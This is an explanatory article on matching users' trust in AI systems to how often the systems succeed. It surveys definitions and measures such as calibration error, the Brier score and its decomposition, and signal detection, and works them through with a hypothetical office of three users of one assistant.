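# Matching users' trust in AI systems to how often the systems succeed

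## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to match its success rate?

Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in a machine corresponds to how well the machine performs. A user with calibrated trust expects an AI system to succeed about as often as it actually does. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1980s, when early studies of computer decision aids found people following advice that was clearly wrong. Researchers also blamed accidents of the period on operators who disregarded correct information from their control systems. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids, and a research field grew from there.

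Many later studies start from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that opens with failures caused by too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over while it flew the plane into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use the established terms misuse, for relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, for rejecting what it can do. More trust would have helped the paper mills but not the ship. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), designers of everyday technology once wanted more trust so that people would adopt their products, but now they also have to deal with people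 who trust the products too much.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or pasting a summary into a memo without checking it. They separate the two because earlier writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and the resulting state of vulnerability. They borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A user forms beliefs about a system from experience or hearsay, trusts it to some degree based on those beliefs, intends to use it or not, and then acts.

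People who trust a system don't always rely on it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, emphasise that people who trust a system highly may still do a task themselves if they see a large risk in handing it over. Behaviour that looks trusting may also come from time pressure or from doing what everyone else does. Someone may even have to rely on a system they think poorly of, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped people match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its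 advice.

The distinction also changes what counts as a mistake. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A single decision can show either, but it can't show whether a user's trust matches the system's success rate. Suppose a user thinks a summary has a 95% chance of being right, accepts it, and it turns out to be wrong. The user has over-relied on that summary, but the 95% estimate may still have been accurate, since a system that succeeds 95% of the time fails one time in twenty.

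Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction for people and says that ideally the two go together. Much of the AI literature uses "trustworthiness" for both the property and the user's impression of it, which is why Schlicker and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trustworthiness relative to a "contract", meaning some stated thing the system is supposed to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trustworthiness is therefore not a single quantity, since the same model can be trustworthy for condensing a report and untrustworthy for finding case law.

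### Trust as a probability

Trust can be compared with a success rate only if both are in the same units. The obvious choice is the probability a user assigns to the system succeeding at a task. One of the definitions of trust that Lee and See collect, from a 1985 paper on close relationships, already ties trust to the subjective probability a person assigns to future events.

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue against reducing trust to a probability estimate. They were replying to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that "trust" adds nothing to talk of risk in commerce and that economists should drop the word. They agree that the notion would be redundant if trust were only a subjective probability. But they hold that trust is a structure of beliefs about the other party, including their competence, willingness and character,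 and that these beliefs explain where the probability comes from. In their example, an anxious father asks his son what a certain boy is like, rather than how probable it is that the boy will harm his daughter. Doubts about competence also call for different precautions from doubts about willingness, even when both lead to the same probability.

Many philosophers would also object that most people rely on software but don't trust it. Annette Baier, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, argued that people can feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed when something they rely on, such as an alarm clock, breaks.

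Neither objection rules out the comparison. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's own model, the beliefs produce a "degree of trust", which the person weighs against a personal threshold of acceptable risk. Calibration needs only that degree, but the degree doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Two users may both give a system a 60% chance of success, one because she thinks the topic is beyond its abilities and the other because he suspects the vendor of cutting corners. They are equally well calibrated, but different evidence would change their minds.

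### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw appropriate trust as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the user's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. The region above it is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. They call the region below it distrust, which may lead to disuse, though later researchers often call it undertrust, as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes. Undertrust is the better term here. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that distrust ordinarily involves suspicion and a negative judgement of somebody, and a user can expect too little of a tool without suspecting it of anything.

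A match also needs some tolerance, because no one's expectation will equal a measured rate to the decimal. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for monitoring trust while people use an AI system, the gap at time *t* is a signed difference,

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t,$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the user's trust and $M_t$ an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. If the gap lies within a threshold $\tau$ on either side of zero, the user counts as well calibrated. A gap above $\tau$ is overtrust and a gap below $-\tau$ is undertrust. With trust at 0.80 and trustworthiness at 0.70, the gap is 0.10, which is overtrust if $\tau$ is 0.05 and acceptable if $\tau$ is 0.15. The designer has to pick the threshold, and a lower one suits riskier work.

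Besides calibration, trust has resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose one system succeeds 50% of the time and another 99%, and a user trusts them 80% and 85%. The user's trust differs by only 5 percentage points, although the success rates differ by 49. Trust that varies so little can match a system's success rate only by luck. Jacovi and colleagues propose a related test, in which trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to do what it is trusted to do would change the trust. Calibration doesn't require this causal link. Someone who trusts every machine 84% is calibrated for any machine that succeeds 84% of the time, but their trust wouldn't change if the machine broke.

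Functional specificity is the degree to which a user's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes rather than the capability of the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust reflects changes in capability from moment to moment or context to context, rather than only long-term changes. Lee and See expect that when both are high, trust is more likely to match the capability of a particular part of the system at a particular time. They also report no reliable relation between people's general trust in others and their trust in a specific person. This gives some reason to ask users about each function separately, though the finding may not carry over to machines.

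*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their outputs, treats trust as calibrated when users' trust and reliance follow what the system can actually do under the conditions they encounter. It gives little weight to whether people report high or low trust overall.

### From capability to a success rate

Lee and See use "capability" broadly. They group the information on which people base trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). No natural unit measures all three. One way to measure performance is by a success rate, which is the share of a stated set of uses in which the system's output met a stated standard. If trust is matched to a success rate, process and purpose matter only as evidence about how often the system will succeed.

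Judging trust against a system's success rate makes a claim of overtrust checkable. By contrast, Beltrão and colleagues showed people short videos about facial recognition in policing or biometric payment, gave them a trust questionnaire, and asked them to choose a description of their trust from a seven-step scale. They take the top answer, "I trust it completely", as a sign of possible overtrust and the lowest answers as undertrust. This may be reasonable as an early warning before anyone has used a system. But the scale doesn't take the success rate into account, so the same answer would be interpreted the same way whether the system almost never fails or often fails.

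Measuring a success rate requires a definition of success. A summary might succeed if it contains no false statement, or only if it also leaves out nothing important. A legal citation might succeed if the case exists, or only if the case supports the point. The stricter standard can never give the higher rate, and a user with the looser one in mind will look overtrusting when judged by the stricter one. Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration presupposes an oracle that can judge outputs correct or incorrect, which many real decisions lack. For example, a hiker can check which of two paths is shorter, but may have no way to check which would have been the better choice in a storm.

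### Calibration as forecasters use the word

Weather forecasters had a precise definition of calibration well before AI researchers took up the idea. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, and so on for every figure the forecaster uses. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) defines calibration this way, but requires the proportions to come close only in the long run. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a plot of the observed proportion of rainy days against the forecast probability, where perfect calibration is a diagonal line.

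The definition compares announced figures with what happened, so nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday, or even believe that there is one. However, a single forecast can hardly be judged at all, because a 70% forecast is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) illustrates this with a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands. In the band from 40% to 49%, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%. The forecaster may have slightly underestimated the chance of rain, but with 15 days, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

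Experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated, according to work by Murphy and Winkler that Dawid cites. But Dawid warns that a forecaster who knew only the long-run frequency of rain, and announced that figure every day, would be calibrated too. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the 50% days, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

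In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid describes a survey that asked people in several cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Some in New York and Berlin thought that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a young woman in Amsterdam thought the figure was the amount of rain. The standard meteorological reading is that rain follows on 3 in 10 days with conditions like today's. Forecasters can differ on which days count as like today, so two of them can give different figures for tomorrow and both be calibrated.

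Almost the same definition applies to AI systems. The user corresponds to the forecaster, each use of the system to a day, and success to rain. A user's trust is calibrated if, for each degree of trust *t*, a share *t* of the uses trusted to that degree succeed.

### Three users of one assistant

Suppose an office asks an AI assistant for 80 summaries, of which 76 succeed, and 20 legal citations, of which 8 succeed. In total, 84 of the 100 outputs succeed. Three people in the office, Ana, Ben and Carla, see the same outputs. Before anyone checks an output, each person estimates the probability that it is a success.

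| | Summaries | Legal citations | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Successes | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Success rate | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Ana's trust | 84% | 84% | 84% on average |
| Ben's trust | 95% | 40% | 84% on average |
| Carla's trust | 80% | 100% | 84% on average |

The rates are invented, and twenty citations would be weak evidence in a real office, but this example treats the rates as settled facts about the assistant. The 84% in the last column is its overall success rate, which statisticians also call the base rate. Summaries and citations count as two situations because a user can treat the uses within each as alike and judge the two kinds separately.

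All three users are calibrated if the test is whether average trust equals the overall success rate. Dawid calls this overall calibration and regards it as a minimal sanity check. It can be no more than that, because Carla passes it even though she trusts the citations completely, when most of them fail, and undertrusts the summaries, which nearly always succeed. Her trust is 60 points too high on 20 uses and 15 points too low on 80, so the errors cancel exactly.

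Ana is harder to classify. She trusted 100 outputs at 84%, and 84 of them succeeded, as the forecasters' definition requires. But she trusted the citations at more than twice their success rate, an error Ben avoided with the same outputs. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low functional specificity. Whether she is miscalibrated depends on which uses we include when comparing her trust with the success rate, and she can always tell whether she has asked for a summary or a citation.

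## How is the match between trust and success measured?

Ana, Ben and Carla each gave a percentage for every output, so comparing their trust with the assistant's success rate took only arithmetic. In many studies, participants instead fill in a questionnaire about how much they trust a system, or researchers watch whether people follow its advice. About 40% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed measured trust by what people reported, 26% by behaviour alone and 20% by both, while the rest had no user study. The choice of measure matters because some kinds of data can't reveal overtrust.

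### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000). People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. The designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust and found this scale in 16 of them. Some other studies used only a single question of their own.

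The scale dates from before modern AI, and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether it still works. They showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one of the two perform well and the other perform badly. The bad chatbot claimed that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Trust scores were much higher for the systems that worked well. But the answers didn't fit a single attitude running from distrust to trust. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate factors fitted better, although it still missed one of the researchers' criteria for a good fit. The researchers recommend reporting trust and distrust as two scores.

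The questionnaire picks up large differences between systems, but its ratings aren't in the same unit as a success rate. Suppose a user's average rating is 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while counting steps up from the bottom of the scale gives 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the system succeeds 69% of the time, the user overtrusts it by the first conversion and undertrusts it by the second, and may have had neither figure in mind. Validating the questionnaire more thoroughly wouldn't help, because it has no question about how often the system will succeed.

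Trust and success have no common unit, so researchers usually compare groups. One group uses a reliable system and another uses a less reliable one, and if the first group gives higher trust ratings, researchers count that as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues found this to be the most common method in their review, but they warn that people may rank two systems correctly while overtrusting both.

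Other studies correlate trust with reliability across several systems. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this method, which uses more of the data, but it also can't show whether users trust the systems too much or too little. If four systems succeed 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a user trusts them 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the correlation is 1 even though the user overtrusts all four.

### Stated probabilities

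Asking people for a probability puts their trust in the same units as the system's success rate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw difficult multiple-choice questions and others saw trivia. Participants couldn't see any confidence figure from the model, so they had to judge from the text.

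Stated probabilities can be ambiguous, since someone who types 50% may mean an even chance or "no idea". The participants also received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra by thinking hard about whether an answer was 70% or 80% likely to be correct.

The measured match also depends on which uses the success rate covers. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread roughly evenly over the model's levels of confidence, which raised the share of hard questions. The models got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right. A participant who based their answers on how often such models are right on ordinary questions could look overtrusting on this set.

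Another mistake is to compare a user's confidence with the model's confidence. This measures how well the model communicates its confidence, but whether users trust it the right amount depends on its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues define their "calibration gap" as the difference between user and model confidence, although when they compute scores they compare both with the model's accuracy. The two comparisons can give different results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. A user whose confidence matched the models' stated confidence would overtrust them by 9 percentage points.

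### Mean difference and calibration error

Once there are probabilities and outcomes, the simplest measure is the difference between their averages. Let $p_i$ be the user's trust in output $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over $N$ outputs,

$$\text{mean difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i).$$

A positive result means overtrust on average, and a negative one means undertrust. Ana, Ben and Carla all score 0. The 9-point figure for language models is a mean difference too, and it also hides variation, because the models were more overconfident on harder questions.

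Expected calibration error keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling so easily. The researcher sorts outputs into bins according to the user's trust, finds the gap between average trust and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{trust}(B_m) - \text{success}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$. Ana has only one bin, where trust and success are both 84%, so her error is 0. Ben has two bins and no gap in either, so his error is also 0. Carla's two errors no longer cancel:

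$$0.8 \times |0.80 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |1.00 - 0.40| = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24.$$

The measured error depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, Carla's 80% and 100% fall into different bins and her error is 0.24. With five, the top bin runs from 80% to 100% and contains both. Her average trust and the success rate in that bin are both 84%, so her error is 0.

Narrower bins need more data. If someone judges 40 outputs and spreads them evenly over ten bins, each bin holds four. The success rate in a bin can then only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a user who correctly trusts some outputs at 90% will appear at least 10 points off. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 judgements per person and calculated the error for whole groups instead. This gives steadier numbers, but one person's overtrust can cancel another's undertrust. If one person trusts outputs at 70% that succeed 50% of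 the time, and another trusts outputs at 70% that succeed 90% of the time, the pair look perfectly calibrated.

### The Brier score

Ana and Ben have the same calibration error, yet most people would rather have Ben's judgement. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, separates them. It is the average squared distance between trust and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

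Lower scores are better. When a citation fails, the penalty before averaging is 1 for Carla, whose trust is 100%, about 0.71 for Ana, whose trust is 84%, and 0.16 for Ben, whose trust is 40%. Averaged over all 100 outputs, Carla scores 0.176, Ana 0.134 and Ben 0.086.

The Brier score is strictly proper, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, which means that people get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Suppose a user thinks an output has a chance $q$ of succeeding but states $p$. The expected penalty is

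$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the user states, and the squared term is smallest when $p = q$. A researcher can therefore pay participants by their Brier scores without tempting them to exaggerate. Paying them by calibration error would be a mistake, because anyone who learned the overall success rate could repeat it for every output and get a perfect score.

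In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the derivation for people's stated beliefs. Group the outputs by the trust the user stated. Let $w_k$ be the share of outputs at level $p_k$, $q_k$ the success rate among them, and $\bar{y}$ the overall success rate. By the same algebra as above, the average penalty at each level is $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The $q_k(1-q_k)$ terms, averaged over levels, equal $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the success rates around $\bar{y}$. The Brier score is therefore reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, where

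$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2, \qquad \text{resolution} = \sum_k w_k(\bar{y}-q_k)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

The name "reliability" is misleading, because the term measures miscalibration and a low value is good. It resembles calibration error but squares the gaps between trust and success rate, so large gaps count for more. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between outputs that a user trusts to different degrees, and larger differences lower the score. Uncertainty depends only on the system's overall success rate, so it is the same for everyone judging the same outputs.

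| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.134 | 0.086 | 0.176 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Uncertainty | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The uncertainty term also serves as a benchmark, since it is the score of someone who always states the overall success rate, as Ana does. Ben beats the benchmark by 0.048, all of it from resolution. Carla does worse than the benchmark, so the office would be better off always using 84% than using her estimates.

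Suppose the office has time to check 20 of the 100 outputs. Ben would check the 20 citations, which he trusts least, and find 12 of the 16 errors. Ana has no reason to check one output before another, so she would check 20 at random and find about 3 errors on average. Carla would start with the summaries and find one error on average.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) uses "discrimination" for the part of a score that Ben gains and Ana lacks. AI systems can have a milder form of Ana's problem when they judge their own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence score. Using that score to filter the errors down to 5% would throw away more than half of the correct answers.

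### Two meanings of resolution

Carla's resolution is the same as Ben's, even though she trusts the citations more than the summaries, because Murphy's resolution ignores the direction of the difference. It depends only on whether outputs that got different numbers from the user also had different success rates. Carla did separate the good outputs from the bad ones, but she gave the bad ones the higher number. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. Its resolution is the highest possible, but its reliability term is 1, the worst possible value, and its Brier score is also 1.

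Lee and See used "resolution" to mean how far a user's trust moves when a system's capability changes. Unlike Murphy's resolution, theirs depends on the size of the user's numbers. The user from the previous section, who trusts two systems 80% and 85% when they succeed 50% and 99% of the time, has poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. If the user relies on the two systems equally often, Murphy's resolution is 0.060, the same as for someone who trusted them 50% and 99%. Murphy's scheme instead counts the narrow spread of the user's numbers as miscalibration, which raises the reliability term from 0 to 0.055. A reader therefore has to check the formula to know which kind of resolution a paper reports.

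The area under the curve (AUC), which Steyvers and colleagues used alongside calibration error, does depend on direction. It is the probability that the user trusted a randomly chosen correct output more than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie usually counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Ana scores 0.5, Ben 0.83 and Carla 0.17. Carla's score is below 0.5 because she tends to trust incorrect outputs more than correct ones. But AUC depends only on the order of the trust estimates. Adding 10 points to all of Ben's estimates, with his trust in the summaries capped at 100%, would worsen his calibration at both the top and the bottom but leave his AUC unchanged. A study therefore needs measures of both calibration and discrimination, or a Brier score broken into its parts.

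### Reliance

Behaviour is appealing as evidence because what people do has consequences. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so these counts are weak evidence about research on trust as a whole.

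Agreement is hard to interpret because a person may agree with the AI without having relied on it. If a doctor and a program both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor might have reached that diagnosis anyway. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore gave an answer of their own before seeing the AI's. This makes two finer measures possible:

- relative AI reliance, which concerns cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and is the share of them in which the person switches to the right answer (ten studies);
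- relative self-reliance, which concerns cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and is the share of them in which the person sticks with the right answer (nine studies).

Researchers don't agree on what to call the results. When someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, two of the three frameworks in the review call this appropriate or correct reliance, while the third calls it "beneficial over-reliance".

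All of these measures describe decisions, yet Benk and Sokol observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy a system is and watching how much people rely on it. But what people do also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla skip checking whenever their trust is above a threshold. In low-stakes work, with a threshold of 50%, Ana and Carla accept all 100 outputs. In high-stakes work, with a threshold of 90%, Ana accepts nothing and Carla accepts only the citations, though nobody's trust has changed. Ben accepts the 80 summaries in both cases, so his behaviour wouldn't reveal that the stakes had changed.

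Whether people use an assistant also depends on their own ability. A lawyer who gets 99% of summaries right may ignore an assistant that she correctly expects to get 95% right, while someone who would get half of them right may use it even if they trust it much less.

Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that worked out the ideal behaviour in advance and measured how far people departed from it. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could delegate images to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate. Delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This is close to the best evidence that behaviour can provide, but Wischnewski and colleagues note that a participant might delegate more simply to save effort.

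### Choices treated as probabilities

Some studies try to estimate trust as a probability from repeated choices. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch an animation of coloured dots and then see an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was "Correct" or "Wrong" and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant. Li and Steyvers grouped the trials by confidence score and treated the share of "Correct" answers in each group as the participants' perceived accuracy of the AI. They then used this share in place of stated trust in the formula for expected calibration error.

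The share of "Correct" answers can differ from how accurate participants believe the AI is. Suppose that at some confidence score the AI is right 80% of the time, and a participant knows this. Participants earned a cent for every correct judgement, so this participant would earn the most by answering "Correct" every time and being right on 80% of those trials. Their perceived accuracy would then be measured as 100%, which is 20 points off even though they know the true rate. To get a perfect score, they would have to answer "Correct" on a random 80% of the trials, which would earn them less money because they would be right only 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$).

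Inferring perceived accuracy from people's choices would work if they answered in proportion to their beliefs. Li and Steyvers assume this in their model of the participants, where each answer is a random draw and the probability of "Correct" equals the perceived accuracy. The choices alone can't show whether the assumption is true, because somebody who says "Correct" every time may believe the AI is right 80% or 100% of the time.

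This distortion probably matters little in Li and Steyvers's experiment. For a fully informed participant who always picks the likelier answer, the error on this measure equals the share of trials they get wrong. Li and Steyvers made the confidence scores so informative that an ideal observer could be right 97% of the time, so the distortion for such a participant is only about 3 points. Their finding that people learned from feedback doesn't depend on it. The distortion would be much larger with a more ordinary assistant. Ben, for example, would call every summary correct and every citation wrong and so score 0.12, although his stated probabilities have no calibration error. Asking participants for a percentage would avoid the problem.

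### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory offers a way to analyse choices without turning them into probabilities. Li and Steyvers used it as well. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of correct outputs that the user accepts, and the false alarm rate, $F$, is the share of incorrect outputs that the user accepts. The theory supposes that every output leaves the user with an impression of how good it is. Correct outputs leave a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the user accepts an output if the impression passes some cut-off, called the criterion. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

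$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 means that the user can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

$d'$ is useful because it measures how well a user distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, separately from the user's general readiness to accept outputs (the criterion). Suppose one user accepts 90% of correct outputs and 60% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 40% and 10%. The first looks gullible and the second suspicious, but both have a $d'$ of 1.03 and differ only in their criterion.

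Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this approach to explain why people often get less from AI advice than they could. They analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Treating these averages as one person's hit and false alarm rates gives a $d'$ of about 0.43. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling good advice from bad and also relied on advice too little overall, two problems that a count of how often people followed the AI could not have separated.

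Papers differ in what they count as a hit, so readers need to check the definition before comparing results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI work as a detection task, in which a hit is an error that the user corrects and a false alarm is a true statement that the user changes. A high hit rate in that paper goes with suspicion, whereas in Li and Steyvers it goes with acceptance. According to the 2026 paper, a test that scored only hits would favour people who distrust everything, so its test includes true but surprising statements among the errors.

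Small samples are a problem for $d'$ too. If a user accepts every correct output, $H$ is 1 and $z(H)$ is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. Ana, who accepts everything, would then have a hit rate of 84.5/85 and a false alarm rate of 16.5/17, and her $d'$ would be 0.63 even though she treated every output the same. This spurious result arises because correct outputs far outnumber incorrect ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating $d'$ across several tasks, which at least makes extreme rates less common.

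The same paper describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and presents this as a formal version of Lee and See's calibrated trust. It is closer to their idea of appropriate reliance. A user's criterion may be too lenient because they overestimate the system or because they underestimate how serious an error would be, and only the first is overtrust. To tell which, a researcher still has to ask the user how likely they think the output is to be right.

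## Should trust be compared with the overall success rate or with the rate in each kind of situation?

Whether Ana's 84% trust in every output matches the office assistant's success rate depends on how strictly we define a match. Three conditions for a match are in use, and they differ in which errors in a user's trust they allow.

### Three conditions

Let $T$ be a user's trust in an output, and let $Y$ be 1 if the output succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $S$ be the situation, which is either "summary" or "citation" in the office, and let $r(s)$ be the success rate in situation $s$.

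- Overall calibration, Dawid's minimal check: $E[T] = P(Y=1)$, where $E$ denotes an average.
- Calibration at each level of trust, the forecasters' definition: $P(Y=1 \mid T=t) = t$ for every $t$ the user states.
- Calibration within situations: in each situation, trust equals the success rate there, so $T = r(s)$ whenever $S = s$.

If trust depends only on the situation, calibration within situations guarantees the other two. The outputs trusted to degree $t$ then all come from situations with a success rate of $t$, so a share $t$ of them succeeds. Averaging over the levels of trust gives overall calibration:

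$$P(Y=1 \mid T=t) = \sum_{s:\,r(s)=t} P(S=s \mid T=t)\,r(s) = t,$$
$$E[T] = \sum_t t\,P(T=t) = \sum_t P(Y=1 \mid T=t)\,P(T=t) = P(Y=1).$$

The proof needs the assumption about trust. Suppose summaries succeed 95% of the time, and a user's trust in them varies with her mood between 90% and 100%, averaging 95%. Her average trust matches the success rate, but the summaries she trusts 100% still succeed only 95% of the time.

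A user can meet the first two conditions without matching her trust to the success rate in each kind of situation. Ana meets both, but she trusts summaries 11 points too little and citations 44 points too much.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | yes | yes | yes |
| Calibration at each level of trust | yes | yes | no |
| Calibration within situations | no | yes | no |

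*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap as a fairness problem in lending. Suppose a lender gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that number is the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community. But the lender turns down members who are likely to repay, because they get the same low number as everyone else.

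### The overall rate depends on the mix of uses

An overall success rate is an average of the rates in different situations, weighted by how often each comes up. If citations make up a share $c$ of the office's uses, the assistant's overall rate is

$$0.95(1-c) + 0.40c = 0.95 - 0.55c.$$

The overall success rate is 84% when citations are 20% of uses, and falls to 67.5% when they are half. Ana, who still says 84%, now overtrusts the assistant by 16.5 points, although neither she nor the assistant has changed. Ben's average trust also falls to 67.5%, because he gives his lower number more often.

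A shift in the mix of tasks can even hide an improvement. Suppose a new version of the assistant gets 97% of summaries and 50% of citations right, both higher than before. If the office also starts asking for as many citations as summaries, the overall rate will be 73.5%, down from 84%. Someone who followed only the overall rate would conclude that the new version was worse. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

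A vendor's published success rate has the same weakness, since it reflects the mix of tasks in the vendor's test. To find the rate for a particular person, a researcher would have to sample tasks from that person's own work. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a similar approach in the psychologist Egon Brunswik's study of how people perceive size. He had someone interrupt a graduate student at random during her day, on the street, in the laboratory and at home, and ask which length was most conspicuous to her at that moment. A researcher could interrupt office workers in the same way and ask what they were using the assistant for.

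### The reference class problem

If trust is compared with the success rate for citations, changes in the share of outputs that are citations don't affect the comparison. The same reasoning could support using narrower classes, because a citation may also be about tax law, respond to a long prompt or come from the newest version of the model, and each of these classes can have a different success rate.

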